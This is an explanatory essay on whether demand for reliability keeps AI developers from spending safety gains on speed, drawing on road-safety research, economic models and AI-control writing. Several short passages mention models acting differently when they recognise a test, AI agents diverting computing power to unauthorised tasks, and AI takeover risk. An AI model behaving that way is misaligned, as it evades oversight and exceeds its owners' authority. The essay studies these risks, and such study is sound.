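# Whether commercial demand for reliability keeps AI developers from spending safety gains on speed

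## What does it mean for an AI developer to spend a safety gain?

Risk compensation is the tendency of people to take more risk when something protects them better. Economists also call it offsetting, because the extra risk offsets some or all of the protection. The idea comes from research on road safety, but it applies equally to AI developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. A safety gain is a change that lowers the risk of harm as long as the developer builds the rest of the system, and customers use it, as before. The developer can bank the gain by keeping the lower risk, or spend it by taking more risk, for instance by releasing its next model earlier than it otherwise would have.

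People disagree about whether commercial pressure favours keeping safety gains or spending them on speed. One view is that business customers, insurers and regulators pay for dependable systems, so a developer benefits from keeping its gains. The opposing view is that customers pay mainly for capability, meaning how difficult a task a system can do at all, and cannot see the rare and severe risks that a hasty developer takes.

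### Peltzman and the car safety rules

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would be about 20 percent higher without such devices. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman tested that prediction. He recalls in an interview, Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, that he had a research assistant estimate statistically what the death rate would have been without the rules. He compared the estimate with the actual rate and found no benefit. The result he stated most confidently, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that the rules had "not affected the highway death rate".

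The total number of deaths did not change, but fewer people died inside cars and more pedestrians and motorcyclists died. Peltzman's explanation was that a driver who is less likely to die in a given crash has less reason to avoid crashing, and so drives more "intensely". In a longer monograph published the same year, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) claimed only that the evidence fitted some increase in risk-taking.

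Later researchers mostly kept the theory but doubted the size of the effect. *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (Robertson, 1981) credited the federal standards with about 37,000 fewer deaths in 1975–1978. It also found fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, whereas Peltzman's account predicts more. Seat-belt laws appear to have had similar results. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) found that the stricter laws cut deaths among occupants by 5 to 9 percent, with little sign of extra deaths outside the car, though a few of its alternative calculations did show some. Peltzman now calls his own study "a primitive piece of work". But *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) argues that much of the research on car safety cannot separate a device's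 effect from drivers' responses to it, and cites earlier work by Winston and others in which riskier driving appeared to cancel the benefit of early airbags and antilock brakes.

So Peltzman's study is a poor guide to how much offsetting to expect, but it helps identify what to look for. One factor is how much the person taking the risk stands to gain. The Fraser Institute also reports a 2010 study by Pope and Tollison of NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, where compulsory head-and-neck restraints almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers while the number of accidents per race went up. Driving harder may win a racing driver the race, while it saves a commuter only a few minutes, and a developer competing to release the best model is more like the racing driver. Another factor is who bears the added risk. In Peltzman's account, much of it fell on people outside the car, who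 had neither bought the safety equipment nor chosen the speed.

### How a developer spends a gain

Suppose a developer sells a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on a customer's computers. Its researchers find a training method that halves how often the agent wrongly deletes files. If nothing else changes, customers lose fewer files. But managers may decide that the agent is now safe enough to release in March instead of June. They may also use the method in a more capable model whose mistakes do more damage, let the agent do more without a person approving each step, or cancel a round of testing that no longer seems worth the delay.

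A company can spend a safety gain without anyone there being reckless. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated a "Frontier AI Safety Framework" in 2025. These documents describe how developers plan to manage the risks of more capable models, often by naming thresholds at which further safeguards apply. A threshold limits risk but gives a developer no reason to stay well below it. A company that releases each model as soon as its estimated risk drops under a fixed limit will use every safety gain to release earlier, and may sincerely believe that it never traded safety for speed. The report notes that some companies describe the risk they will tolerate as marginal risk, meaning the risk a new model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose, so their limit can loosen whenever a rival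 releases something more dangerous.

The comparison with cars is imperfect because a driver has the seat belt and also chooses the speed, whereas with AI two parties make the choices. The developer decides what to release and when. The deployer, a business that buys access to the model for its own work or products, decides how much to let it do unsupervised. Even if a developer spends none of a safety gain, its customers could spend it by letting the model do more unsupervised.

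### The offset rate

The offset rate is the share of a safety gain that extra risk-taking uses up. Suppose an AI system causes two accidents in every million tasks, and customers give it 10 million tasks a month. That makes 20 expected accidents. A safety gain then halves the risk per task. With the same use, expected accidents would fall to 10. But customers, reassured, double their use to 20 million tasks, and expected accidents return to 20. The offset rate is 100 percent. Had use grown by only half, there would have been 15 accidents and an offset rate of 50 percent, and had it tripled there would have been 30, for an offset rate of 200 percent: the safer system would have left more harm behind it than the old one. In general:

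offset rate = (actual risk − risk with the whole gain kept) ÷ (risk without the gain − risk with the whole gain kept)

When accidents differ in severity, "risk" here has to mean expected harm, because a developer can also use up a safety gain by letting accidents become rarer but worse.

A high offset rate does not prove that anyone acted badly. In the example, customers got twice as much work done for the same number of accidents, and they may reasonably prefer that. The case is different if the accidents harm people who had no say and get none of the benefit.

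The rate is also hard to measure, because only the extra use caused by the safety gain counts. Companies have been adopting AI quickly anyway, and developers would have kept releasing more capable models without the gain, so an investigator has to estimate how much use there would have been without it. Peltzman had the same problem with American roads, and researchers there still disagree despite having decades of death counts.

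### Visible reliability and tail risk

"Safety" covers both visible reliability and tail risk. Visible reliability is how dependably a system does its ordinary tasks, as far as a buyer can observe in trials and daily use. Tail risk is the chance of severe failures so rare that most buyers will never experience one.

A company that tries out a coding agent on 10,000 tasks will learn a lot about its ordinary errors but little about its rare disasters. If the agent makes errors on 3 percent of tasks, the company will see about 300 of them. If it also has a one-in-a-million chance per task of destroying a customer's records, the company has about a one-in-a-hundred chance of seeing that happen during the trial. With a rival agent that is ten times safer, the chance is about one in a thousand. Almost every trial of either product will end without a disaster, so the buyer will have no grounds for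 paying more for the safer one. The seller can't simply supply the risk figure either. Bengio and colleagues point out that mature safety-critical industries often have to give robust, quantified assurances of safety, but that computer scientists cannot yet give such an assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

The dispute therefore depends on how closely visible reliability and tail risk are linked. Sometimes small failures and catastrophes have the same cause. An agent that misreads instructions will cause many small annoyances and, very rarely, a catastrophe. A developer that trains the agent to misread instructions less often, in order to please its customers, also makes a catastrophe less likely, so the customers pay for a reduction in tail risk without knowing it.

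Other severe failures have different causes from ordinary errors. A criminal may get around a model's safeguards without affecting the quality of anyone else's work. Or a model may behave well when it recognises a test and differently in real use; according to Bengio and colleagues, it has become more common for models to distinguish between the two. Paying for reliability does not protect against these failures, and it can do harm. If ordinary errors halve, customers double their use, and the chance of disaster per task stays the same, expected disasters double even though the product has improved for every customer.

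The same gap exists in medicine. In his study of the American drug market, Peltzman estimated that at most 10 percent of the drugs on sale before 1962 were ineffective, and he credited this to the market's penalties on sellers of ineffective drugs. Yet thalidomide, which caused the disaster that prompted the 1962 drug law, was quite effective against morning sickness, as the Fraser Institute observes. The harm appeared later, in children born with shortened or missing limbs. A market can be good at weeding out ineffective products and still miss this kind of danger.

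### The case that safety sells, and the case that it does not

Optimists argue that customers will pay more for reliable AI systems because failures cost them money. A bank that loses money when its AI system mishandles payments, for example, can switch to another developer. Customers will also give a dependable system work they would never trust to an erratic one, so a safety gain can open a market that a faster release would not. Insurers and regulators add to the pressure because they see accidents across many deployers and can notice dangers too rare for any single deployer to encounter. If all this holds, a developer that spends a safety gain on speed gives up revenue it could have earned by selling a more reliable system.

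Clara Chappaz and Peter Kyle, then the French and British ministers responsible for AI, wrote that "There will be no adoption of this technology without safety" in a foreword to the first edition of Bengio (2025), *International AI Safety Report*, but they gave no figures to support the claim. Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the report, writes more cautiously that releasing risky models could damage users' trust and a company's reputation, which might create stronger long-term incentives for safety than short-term competition suggests. The 2026 edition also includes a warning that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow adoption.

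The gap in this argument is that reputation discourages developers from spending a safety gain on speed only where customers can tell developers apart. If a serious accident frightens customers away from AI in general, the careful developer loses sales along with the careless one, and neither has much reason of its own to hold back.

The pessimists see an ordinary market failure, for reasons set out in both editions of the safety report. Training a leading model is very expensive, while serving one more customer costs little. Bengio gives an estimated 40 million dollars for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and a few cents for answering a query. By the 2026 edition, the cost of developing a leading model had reached hundreds of millions. In such a market, the leader can capture most of the customers even if they like its product only slightly better. This gives a developer a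 strong incentive to cut its tests short if that could put it in the lead, and a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. Bengio cites early commercial aviation as a precedent, in which airlines with thin margins sometimes cut corners on safety procedures to keep fares competitive.

Much of the harm also falls on people who are not customers. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI-made intimate images, whose victims suffer harm that never appears in the developer's accounts. A company has less reason to pay to prevent harms that are spread thinly, arrive late or are hard to trace to their source, and it is unclear how far existing liability law would make it pay for them afterwards. They add that a developer on which whole sectors depend may expect governments to rescue it and therefore take more risk, though they call the evidence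 for this effect mixed.

Strictly, these are reasons why developers might invest too little in safety. Offsetting concerns what they do with the safety they already have, and a developer that invests little may still keep a safety gain that took little effort. The argument also applies to offsetting where the main drawback of safety is delay. If every week of waiting loses customers, and only the fear of an accident is holding a release back, then anything that reduces the fear brings the release forward. The more the fear was delaying the release, the further forward it can come.

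### What evidence there is to go on

Bengio wrote in January 2025 that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, so he relied on economic theory and studies of other fields. A direct study would track a series of safety gains at several companies and record how many weeks each took off the release date, which tests managers dropped, and how much more the next model could do. Developers have this information but disclose little of it. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders often cannot see the safety problems that arise during development.

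The evidence therefore has to be indirect. Economic models can show which conditions would make a developer keep its safety gains, but not whether those conditions hold. Measurements of AI systems can show whether rare failures decline along with ordinary errors. Surveys and purchasing data bear on what customers want, and purchasing data is stronger evidence because buyers can tell a surveyor that safety comes first without spending anything on it. The months after the AI incidents of 2026 offer something closer to a test, because customers then had a public reason to leave particular developers. Insurance terms and regulation show whether anyone charges a developer for risks that its customers cannot see. Aviation, medicine and other older industries have much longer records of accidents and sales, but their products did not change every few months.

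## When would demand for reliability stop a developer from spending safety gains?

Customers can punish unreliable products without stopping a developer from spending its safety gains. To see how, we can start with a developer that has no customers or rivals, and add customers later. The economist Philip Trammell modeled such a developer in *Notes on risk compensation* (2024). His example is an AI developer whose system might cause human extinction, but he points out that the same formula fits anyone who deploys something with a chance of one fixed bad outcome. For a company, that outcome could be an accident serious enough to put it out of business.

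### One developer and one risk

The developer takes the amount of safety work, S, as given and chooses capability, C. Trammell uses C for how capable the system is, how widely the developer deploys it, or both, and measures it in units of value to the developer. If nothing goes wrong, the developer gets C + k, where k is what the developer would get without the system, such as profits from older and safer products. If the catastrophe happens, the developer gets nothing and loses k as well.

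The chance of avoiding the catastrophe, which Trammell calls survival, is exp(−C/S), meaning the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power −C/S. Survival is certain when C is zero and becomes less likely as C rises, but it falls more slowly when there has been more safety work. The developer therefore maximises:

expected payoff = exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

Adding a little capability raises the payoff from surviving by the same amount. It also cuts the chance of survival, by a fraction 1/S of its current value for each unit of C, and the developer then stands to lose C + k. The gain is larger than the loss as long as C + k is less than S, so the developer stops at:

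C = S − k

If S is smaller than k, the developer releases nothing. Otherwise, substituting its choice into the survival formula gives a survival chance of exp(−(1 − k/S)).

When k is zero, survival is 1/e, or 37 percent, whatever S is, because a developer that doubles its safety work also doubles capability, leaving the risk unchanged. When k is 1, raising S from 2 to 4 lowers survival from 61 to 47 percent, because the developer raises capability from 1 to 3. If capability had stayed at 1, survival would have risen to 78 percent.

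| Value of doing without the system (k) | Survival with S = 2 | Survival with S = 4 | Offset rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 22% | 29% | 75% |
| 0 | 37% | 37% | 100% |
| 1 | 61% | 47% | 178% |

A developer with more to lose has a higher offset rate because its existing business restrains it less as safety work increases. With little safety work, that business is most of what the developer has at stake, and protecting it keeps the developer cautious. As more safety work makes greater capability worth the risk, the new system becomes the larger part of the stake. This developer does little harm only while it has too little safety work to make a release worthwhile. The offset rate falls below 100 percent only if k is negative, which means that the developer would rather have the catastrophe than go without the system.

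Trammell explains the result by comparing safety work to a price cut. With twice as much safety work, the developer can have twice the capability at the same chance of survival, so a given level of capability carries less risk. A shopper who finds carrots at half price may buy more carrots and the same number of potatoes. Similarly, a developer that finds capability less risky may choose more capability and no more safety.

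The 37 percent figure depends on the survival formula, but full offsetting can occur under other formulas too. In reply to a reader who doubted the shape of the curve, Trammell tried survival of 1 − C²/S instead. With k at zero, survival is then two thirds for every value of S. Full offsetting depends on safety work letting the developer raise capability by some multiple without changing the risk. Trammell therefore recommends looking for work that makes a modest system safer but does less for the more powerful system the developer was afraid to release, since this gives the developer less reason to move up.

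### When more capability stops being worth having

Trammell's next version adds a limit past which more capability no longer benefits the developer. Below that limit, the developer behaves as before. Once there is enough safety work to reach the limit, the developer has no reason to trade further safety gains for capability, so it keeps them.

With k at 1 and a limit of 3, for example, survival falls from 100 percent to 47 percent as S rises from 1 to 4, where the developer reaches the limit. Survival then recovers to 69 percent when S is 8 and 83 percent when S is 16. A researcher would therefore conclude that safety work backfires or find no offsetting, depending on whether they studied only values of S below 4 or only values above it.

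Trammell thinks aviation followed this path. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early safety improvements made flying common, which increased the number of crashes. Later improvements greatly reduced the chance of a crash per flight, because airlines had little to gain by giving them up. Reckless flying would save passengers only a little on the ticket and a few minutes of safety video. NASCAR drivers have much more to gain from taking risks, since a little more speed can win a race. Trammell suspects that this largely explains why they offset more of their safety improvements than airlines do.

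He doesn't take the sudden switch at the limit literally. Making planes 1 percent safer would probably make pilots slightly more careless, or lead people to fly slightly more, even now. He also notes that people take time to respond to a safety gain, and that the risk is lower until they do. This delay makes offsetting less harmful but harder to detect, since someone who looks a month after a safety improvement may see no faster release and wrongly conclude that none will ever come.

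### Is there any restraint to relax?

In the comments under *Notes on risk compensation*, a reader objected that the model applies only if developers show "meaningful restraint", which the AI industry may lack. If developers are already going as fast as their money and chips allow, a safety gain cannot speed them up, so safety work is simply good. The reader conceded that developers might become more cautious later, and that earlier safety work would then reduce their caution. But much of that work also helps people agree on how large the risks are, which could stop the most optimistic developer from pressing ahead alone.

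Trammell largely agreed about the present. He thought AI systems in 2024 were neither very capable nor very dangerous, so safety concerns were not keeping capability far below the level developers would otherwise choose. He expected this to change if systems came to offer enormous benefits and pose large risks, because a developer would then have a reason to limit capability and a great deal to gain from raising it.

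In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) starts from that call. Later that month six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not address how fast they develop AI, as the economist Li Gan notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The reader's objection is therefore weaker than it was in 2024, but neither the call nor the accord shows how much speed any developer is giving up for safety.

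The objection also affects how to read a low offset rate, because a developer that was never cautious has no caution to relax and so will show no offsetting.

### Customers who set a minimum standard

The next two calculations add customers to Trammell's model. They are not part of his work, and their numbers are made up for illustration.

Suppose first that customers can see a system's whole risk of failure and refuse to buy any system that is less than 90 percent reliable. The developer must keep exp(−C/S) at 0.9 or above, so C can be at most 0.105 × S. If k is zero and S is 10, a developer without customers would choose a capability of 10 and run a 63 percent risk of failure. The customers' requirement limits capability to 1.05 and the risk to 10 percent.

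That very large improvement comes entirely from customers' demand. But if safety work then doubles to 20, capability can rise to 2.11 before reliability drops to 90 percent, and the developer raises capability to that limit because a more capable system earns more. Risk stays at 10 percent. It would have fallen to about 5 percent if the developer had left capability alone, so the offset rate is 100 percent, just as it was without customers.

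In this case, demand sets the current level of risk but doesn't help the developer keep a further safety gain. The offset rate describes how much of that next gain the developer spends. The two can vary independently, so an industry with low risk may still spend every gain. If business customers insist on dependable products, we can infer something about the level of risk, but not that the next safety gain will make anyone safer.

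A firm minimum standard moves the offset rate to 100 percent whatever the value of k. With k at 1, a standard of 90 percent lowers the rate from 178 percent to 100, because the developer can no longer let reliability fall. With k at −1, it raises the rate from 75 percent to 100, though the risk is far lower than before. Trammell's treatment of mistaken developers also shows that the level of risk and the offset rate can change separately. A developer that believes it has done twice as much safety work as it has will choose C = 2S − k. With k at zero, this mistake cuts its survival chance from 37 percent to 14, but the chance stays at 14 percent however much S rises, so the offset rate is still 100 percent.

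Regulators face a similar choice. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares a cap on a developer's monthly chance of catastrophe with rules that fix how the developer divides its computing power. In his scenario, which is based on judgements rather than measured risks, a cap that would delay development by a year delays it by 25 months if safety research is half as productive as expected, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Better safety research therefore lets a developer under the cap move faster. Under rules on computing power, the dates stay the same however productive the research is, and the risk varies instead.

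Customers could in principle impose either kind of limit. If a bank lets an AI system make payments as soon as its error rate drops below a threshold, that rule works like the cap. A bank could instead limit autonomy directly by requiring a person to approve every payment, however good the system becomes, and better reliability would then mean fewer bad payments.

### Customers who see only part of the risk

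In the calculation with the 90 percent standard, customers could see everything that might go wrong. Since most buyers' trials reveal only ordinary failures, the next illustration splits risk in two. T is tail safety, or how well the system avoids rare disasters, and V is visible reliability. The developer now maximises:

expected payoff = C × exp(−C/T − θC/V)

The first part of the exponent gives the chance of avoiding a disaster that would wipe out the developer's earnings. The second gives the share of potential sales that it keeps after customers react to ordinary failures, and θ (theta) measures how harshly they react. This is Trammell's formula with k at zero and with 1/T + θ/V in place of 1/S, so the best choice is:

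C = 1 ÷ (1/T + θ/V)

With θ = 1, T = 10 and V = 1, the developer chooses a capability of 0.91, and tail risk is 8.7 percent. Ordinary failures limit capability much more than disasters do, because they contribute 1 to the sum in brackets and disasters contribute 0.1.

| | Capability | Tail risk |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.91 | 8.7% |
| Visible reliability doubles (V = 2) | 1.67 | 15.4% |
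| Tail safety doubles (T = 20) | 0.95 | 4.7% |
| Both double | 1.82 | 8.7% |

When visible reliability doubles, the developer can release a system 83 percent more capable, and customers still see slightly fewer ordinary failures than before. But the chance of a disaster nearly doubles, because the more capable system can do more damage and is no better at avoiding disasters. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from earlier industrial disasters, warns that it is easy to confuse improvements in performance with improvements in safety, and a customer reassured by the drop in ordinary failures would be making that mistake.

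If tail safety doubles instead, the developer still cannot raise capability much, because ordinary failures would drive customers away. Tail risk falls to 4.7 percent, close to the 4.4 percent it would have reached with no change in capability, so about 95 percent of the gain survives. Customers therefore keep the developer from trading the safety gain for capability, even though they know nothing about tail risk.

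This is the best case for the optimists, and it depends on tail safety improving by itself. If both kinds of safety double, tail risk returns to 8.7 percent. Tail risk in this model depends only on θ × T/V, so developers can improve both kinds of safety equally for years without lowering the chance of a disaster. That weakens the optimists' hope about failures with a common cause, such as an agent misreading its instructions. Fixing the cause improves T and V together, but the developer can use the whole improvement to sell more capable systems. Customers can still lower tail risk by becoming stricter. If they react twice as harshly to ordinary failures, raising θ to 2, tail risk falls to 4.7 percent, the same as when T alone doubles.

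The illustration leaves out rivals and treats the two kinds of failure as independent. It also assumes, generously, that the developer knows T and bears the whole cost of a disaster. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divert computing power to tasks that the owners never authorised. The probability of an economy-wide loss rises with the total amount diverted, but each investor ignores its own contribution to that probability.

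If the developer in the illustration ignored disasters in the same way, it would set capability by ordinary failures alone. Capability would be 1, and tail risk would be 9.5 percent, slightly higher than before. Doubling tail safety would cut the risk to 4.9 percent, and the developer would spend none of the gain, because the risk of disasters had not been holding it back. But such a developer would have no commercial reason to pay for tail safety, so the gain would have to come from outside researchers, a regulator's demand, or as a by-product of other work.

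Pinter also describes offsetting that can happen without anyone taking more risks. If one firm pays to check its AI agents more closely, they divert less. If every firm does so, the agents do more useful work, firms compete for human workers to work alongside them, and wages rise. Higher wages make useful work less profitable, so agents that value their firm's profit have more reason to divert, which cancels part of the benefit of closer checking.

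### A safety budget in place of a calculation

The reasoning so far assumes that a developer weighs risk against capability as if by calculation. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might act against their developers, describes the tradeoff more loosely. Its post *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* assumes that a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. Usefulness can mean, for instance, how fast the developer makes progress, so a precaution might slow its work by 20 percent. Anyone who wants more safety can then either invent techniques that provide more of it for the same loss of usefulness, or persuade the developer to accept a larger loss, which the post calls increasing the safety budget.

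Suppose a developer with such a budget accepts working 10 percent more slowly to monitor its AI agents, and researchers find a way of monitoring that catches twice as many dangerous actions with the same delay. If the developer still accepts the 10 percent slowdown, it keeps the whole safety gain. In Trammell's model, it would instead respond to the better monitoring by doing something riskier. Which description fits better depends on how a company makes decisions. A fixed share of staff or computing power for safety works like a budget, while a rule that lets managers release a model once its estimated risk is low enough works like the minimum standard. Even a budget may not last, because managers who find that a 5 percent slowdown now provides as much safety as 10 percent used to may cut the slowdown to 5 percent.

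Redwood Research expects the tradeoff model to work in two situations. In the first, the developer shares the safety advocate's beliefs but is in a hurry, perhaps because a worse competitor is close behind. In the second, the developer doesn't share those beliefs but will make concessions up to some overall limit, for example to keep valued employees, and those employees know which concessions to ask for. In both situations, the developer adopts the measures that reduce risk most relative to the burden they impose.

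The model fails when the pressure comes from people who see the risk differently. The post mentions regulators, governments, poorly informed staff and the public. A developer then chooses whatever satisfies those people most easily, and how much a measure reduces risk has much less influence on whether the developer adopts it. Customers who cannot see tail risk seem to create the same problem. They may ask for a certificate or a long list of safeguards, and a developer can supply either without raising T.

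In theory, a legal limit on the yearly risk of an AI takeover would solve this, because a developer would look for the cheapest way to meet it. The post considers such a limit implausible. It expects companies to run takeover risks of around 10 or 20 percent a year, which any government that believed the figures would treat as an emergency. A company that passed a risk test under those conditions would probably have passed because the assessment was wrong. Customers' standards have the same weakness, because a 90 percent minimum limits only the failures that somebody measures.

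This is a good reason to distrust precise offset rates like those in the tables. It is a weaker objection to the claim that customers hold the developer back, because a company that loses customers whenever its system fails at ordinary tasks has a reason to keep that system modest even without a theory of risk.

### What customers would have to want

Demand can preserve safety gains if customers' standards rise as systems improve. In the illustration of the 90 percent minimum, suppose customers respond to the doubling of safety work by asking for 92 percent. The developer still spends 59 percent of the gain. If customers ask for 95 percent, the developer spends none of it. To protect every gain in full, customers have to halve the failures they tolerate about as often as safety work doubles. A standard that rises more slowly protects only part of each gain.

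People tend to want more safety as they grow richer. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that technological progress can reduce danger in the long run partly because a wealthier planner will pay more for safety. Their planner, however, decides for all of society and counts every loss. A business customer may tighten its standards as it gives AI more important work, but it has reason to do so only for failures that would cost it money.

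Alternatively, demand for capability could level off, as demand for reckless flying did. The economist Charles Jones models how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for AI-driven growth, and his results depend heavily on whether the benefits of growth level off. If extra consumption keeps adding to well-being as economists' logarithmic formula implies, large gains can justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. If well-being approaches a ceiling, the acceptable risk is much lower. The same reasoning applies to what a developer's customers will pay for, although they are not a society choosing its own risk of extinction. A company that wants AI only to sort its invoices may soon have all the capability it can use, while one that hopes to automate its research may still want more. A developer that sells one general-purpose model to both will have reason to keep increasing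 its capability for the second.

Redwood Research similarly concludes that a more powerful developer will spend more on safety if each further increase in progress is worth less than the last. It adds that the effect is weaker than one might expect, because advances leak to competitors through products, new hires and hacking.

Even where standards stay fixed and demand for capability has no foreseeable limit, demand for reliability can preserve improvements in tail safety, provided that the need for visible reliability is what limits release. There is some evidence that it does limit release for products built on AI agents. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of people who develop such products, found that they paid more attention to risks close to the product, such as inaccurate models and errors that build up over many steps, than to harm further downstream. They ranked risks by what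 they thought would make the business succeed. Some of their precautions also made the products less agentic, so worry about visible failures was limiting autonomy.

But this protection weakens as products improve. If visible reliability in the second illustration rises from 1 to 10 while tail safety stays at 10, tail risk climbs from 8.7 to 39 percent. Disasters now hold the developer back as much as ordinary failures do, and the developer keeps only 64 percent of the gain when tail safety doubles, compared with 95 percent before. Tail risk would stay at 8.7 percent only if tail safety also improved tenfold or customers became ten times as harsh about the remaining ordinary failures. Developers have a reason to improve visible reliability because customers notice it, but tail safety will keep pace only if the same work happens to improve it or someone has another reason to pay for it. Research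 that serves more than one purpose can also work against safety. Gan (2026) observes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that legitimate safety research can also advance capability.

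## Does competition make safety more or less profitable?

Competition makes safety more profitable when companies compete for customers who suffer from errors and can buy elsewhere, and less profitable when they compete for a large prize that goes mainly to whoever arrives first. Economists have modelled AI both ways. Some study the trade between developers and the businesses that build on their systems, and others study developers racing towards far more capable AI.

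### Deployers who pay for errors

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers one developer that sells access to its model to several competing deployers. Its example is travel agencies that use the model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, but the developer loses nothing directly.

The developer first decides how much safety work to do, then negotiates a fee with each agency separately. Next, each agency decides how much safety work to add, and finally the agencies compete for travellers. At each step, every company does whatever earns it the most, given what has already happened.

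Tsoy measures safety work by the number of examples a company collects for safety training. The developer's examples are less relevant to travel agencies than the agencies' own, so n of them count only as n^ρ, where ρ (rho) is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, for instance, 400 of the developer's examples do as much good as 20 of an agency's. Each agency then adds this much (k has nothing to do with Trammell's k):

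k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

In other words, an agency has a target, k_m, and makes up whatever the developer leaves undone. The target is:

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here b is how much poor safety training costs the agency, β (beta) is how quickly accidents decline as the agency collects more examples, A is how much profit the agency loses when its cost per sale rises, and λ (lambda) is the cost of collecting one example. The target is higher in a bigger market, where each agency has more sales to protect. It is lower when examples are expensive or when the agency has high costs that safety work cannot reduce, such as the cost of running the model.

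Suppose the target for total safety is 100 and the developer contributes 20, so each agency adds 80. If the developer raises its contribution to 60, each agency cuts its own to 40 and the total stays at 100. The offset rate is 100 percent, because the agencies have used the whole gain to lower their costs. If the developer then goes from 60 to 120, the agencies stop their own work and the total rises to 120, when it would have reached 160 if each had kept adding 40. If accidents are inversely proportional to total safety, the offset rate for this second improvement is 56 percent. The agencies then have nothing left to cut, so any further improvement by the developer makes the chatbot safer by the full amount.

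Tsoy treats the two companies' safety work as interchangeable, which is reasonable for training examples but less so for other precautions. If an agency stops having staff check the chatbot's answers because the chatbot now makes few ordinary mistakes, it also loses a chance to catch the rare serious ones. Total visible reliability could then stay the same while tail risk rises.

### Why deployers do more than the industry wants and the developer may do less

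An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. Those sales benefit the agency but not the industry, so competing agencies generally do more safety work than would maximise the industry's total profit. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to made-up values: the agencies' services are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), β is 1, and the target is 100 when there are five agencies. It assumes the agencies still do part of the safety work themselves.

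| Number of deployers | Total safety that competing deployers aim for | Total that would maximise industry profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 121 | 105 |
| 5 | 100 | 65 |
| 10 | 81 | 40 |

As the number of agencies grows, the gap between the two columns widens but the amount of safety falls. Each agency has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of safety work, so it does less. Competition therefore produces more safety than the industry would choose if its members acted together, but a market with ten competitors is less safe than a market with two. The trend can reverse if there are many agencies. The developer's safety work benefits all of them at once, so with enough agencies it becomes profitable for the developer to do so much that the agencies stop doing their own.

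The developer's incentive is weaker because it earns money from safety only through its fees. It negotiates those fees after it has paid for the safety work, and each agency keeps part of the benefit. Suppose the industry would do best if the developer collected 3,600 examples, a contribution of 60. If the developer charges by subscription and has half the bargaining power, it collects only 900, a contribution of 30. The agencies would together be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates alone and has no reason to pay for a benefit that goes to the others.

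In this range, the shortfall makes safety more expensive but doesn't lower it, since the agencies still bring the total to 100. The developer also doesn't respond to the cost of accidents until its own safety work has replaced all of the agencies' work. Until then, the developer's work is worth only what it saves the agencies in collecting examples. If accidents become twice as costly, the agencies raise their target from 100 to 141 and do all of the extra work.

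Demand for reliability may make the finished product more reliable without giving the developer any reason to improve the underlying model. This weakens the optimists' argument that such demand keeps developers from spending safety gains on speed.

### Regulation in the same market

Tsoy also examines two kinds of minimum safety standard, assuming the regulator can enforce them perfectly. A standard for the finished product has no effect if it is below the agencies' target of 100. If it is higher, such as 120, the companies must raise total safety to that level. A standard for the developer's model can leave the total unchanged. If an audit forces the developer to raise its safety level from 20 to 60, the agencies reduce their own safety work by the same amount. The total rises only if the standard requires the developer alone to exceed 100.

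Fines raise safety by making accidents more costly to the agencies, and subsidies raise it by making safety work cheaper. Shifting part of the agencies' existing liability to the developer changes only the fees, because the developer charges the agencies more to cover it. Rules that are too strict can make the model unprofitable, so agencies may stop using it or the developer may leave the market.

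A standard does not reduce total safety in any of these cases. Tsoy contrasts this with an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in which a weak safety rule can lead companies to do less safety work. That model has one developer and one deployer, uses a different formula for the cost of safety, and leaves out competition among deployers and bargaining over fees. It is hard to tell which of these differences causes the reduction.

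Tsoy's model has a single developer. Tsoy argues in an appendix that having several would change their fees but not the amount of safety work, provided that deployers find it costly to switch. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only errors that become predictably rarer as companies collect more data. The developer cannot choose to release earlier or to build a more capable system, and safety work never makes its product less useful. The model can therefore show deployers spending a safety gain, but not a developer spending one on speed.

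### Developers racing for a prize

In race models, safety takes time or resources that a developer could have used to get ahead. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms trying to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

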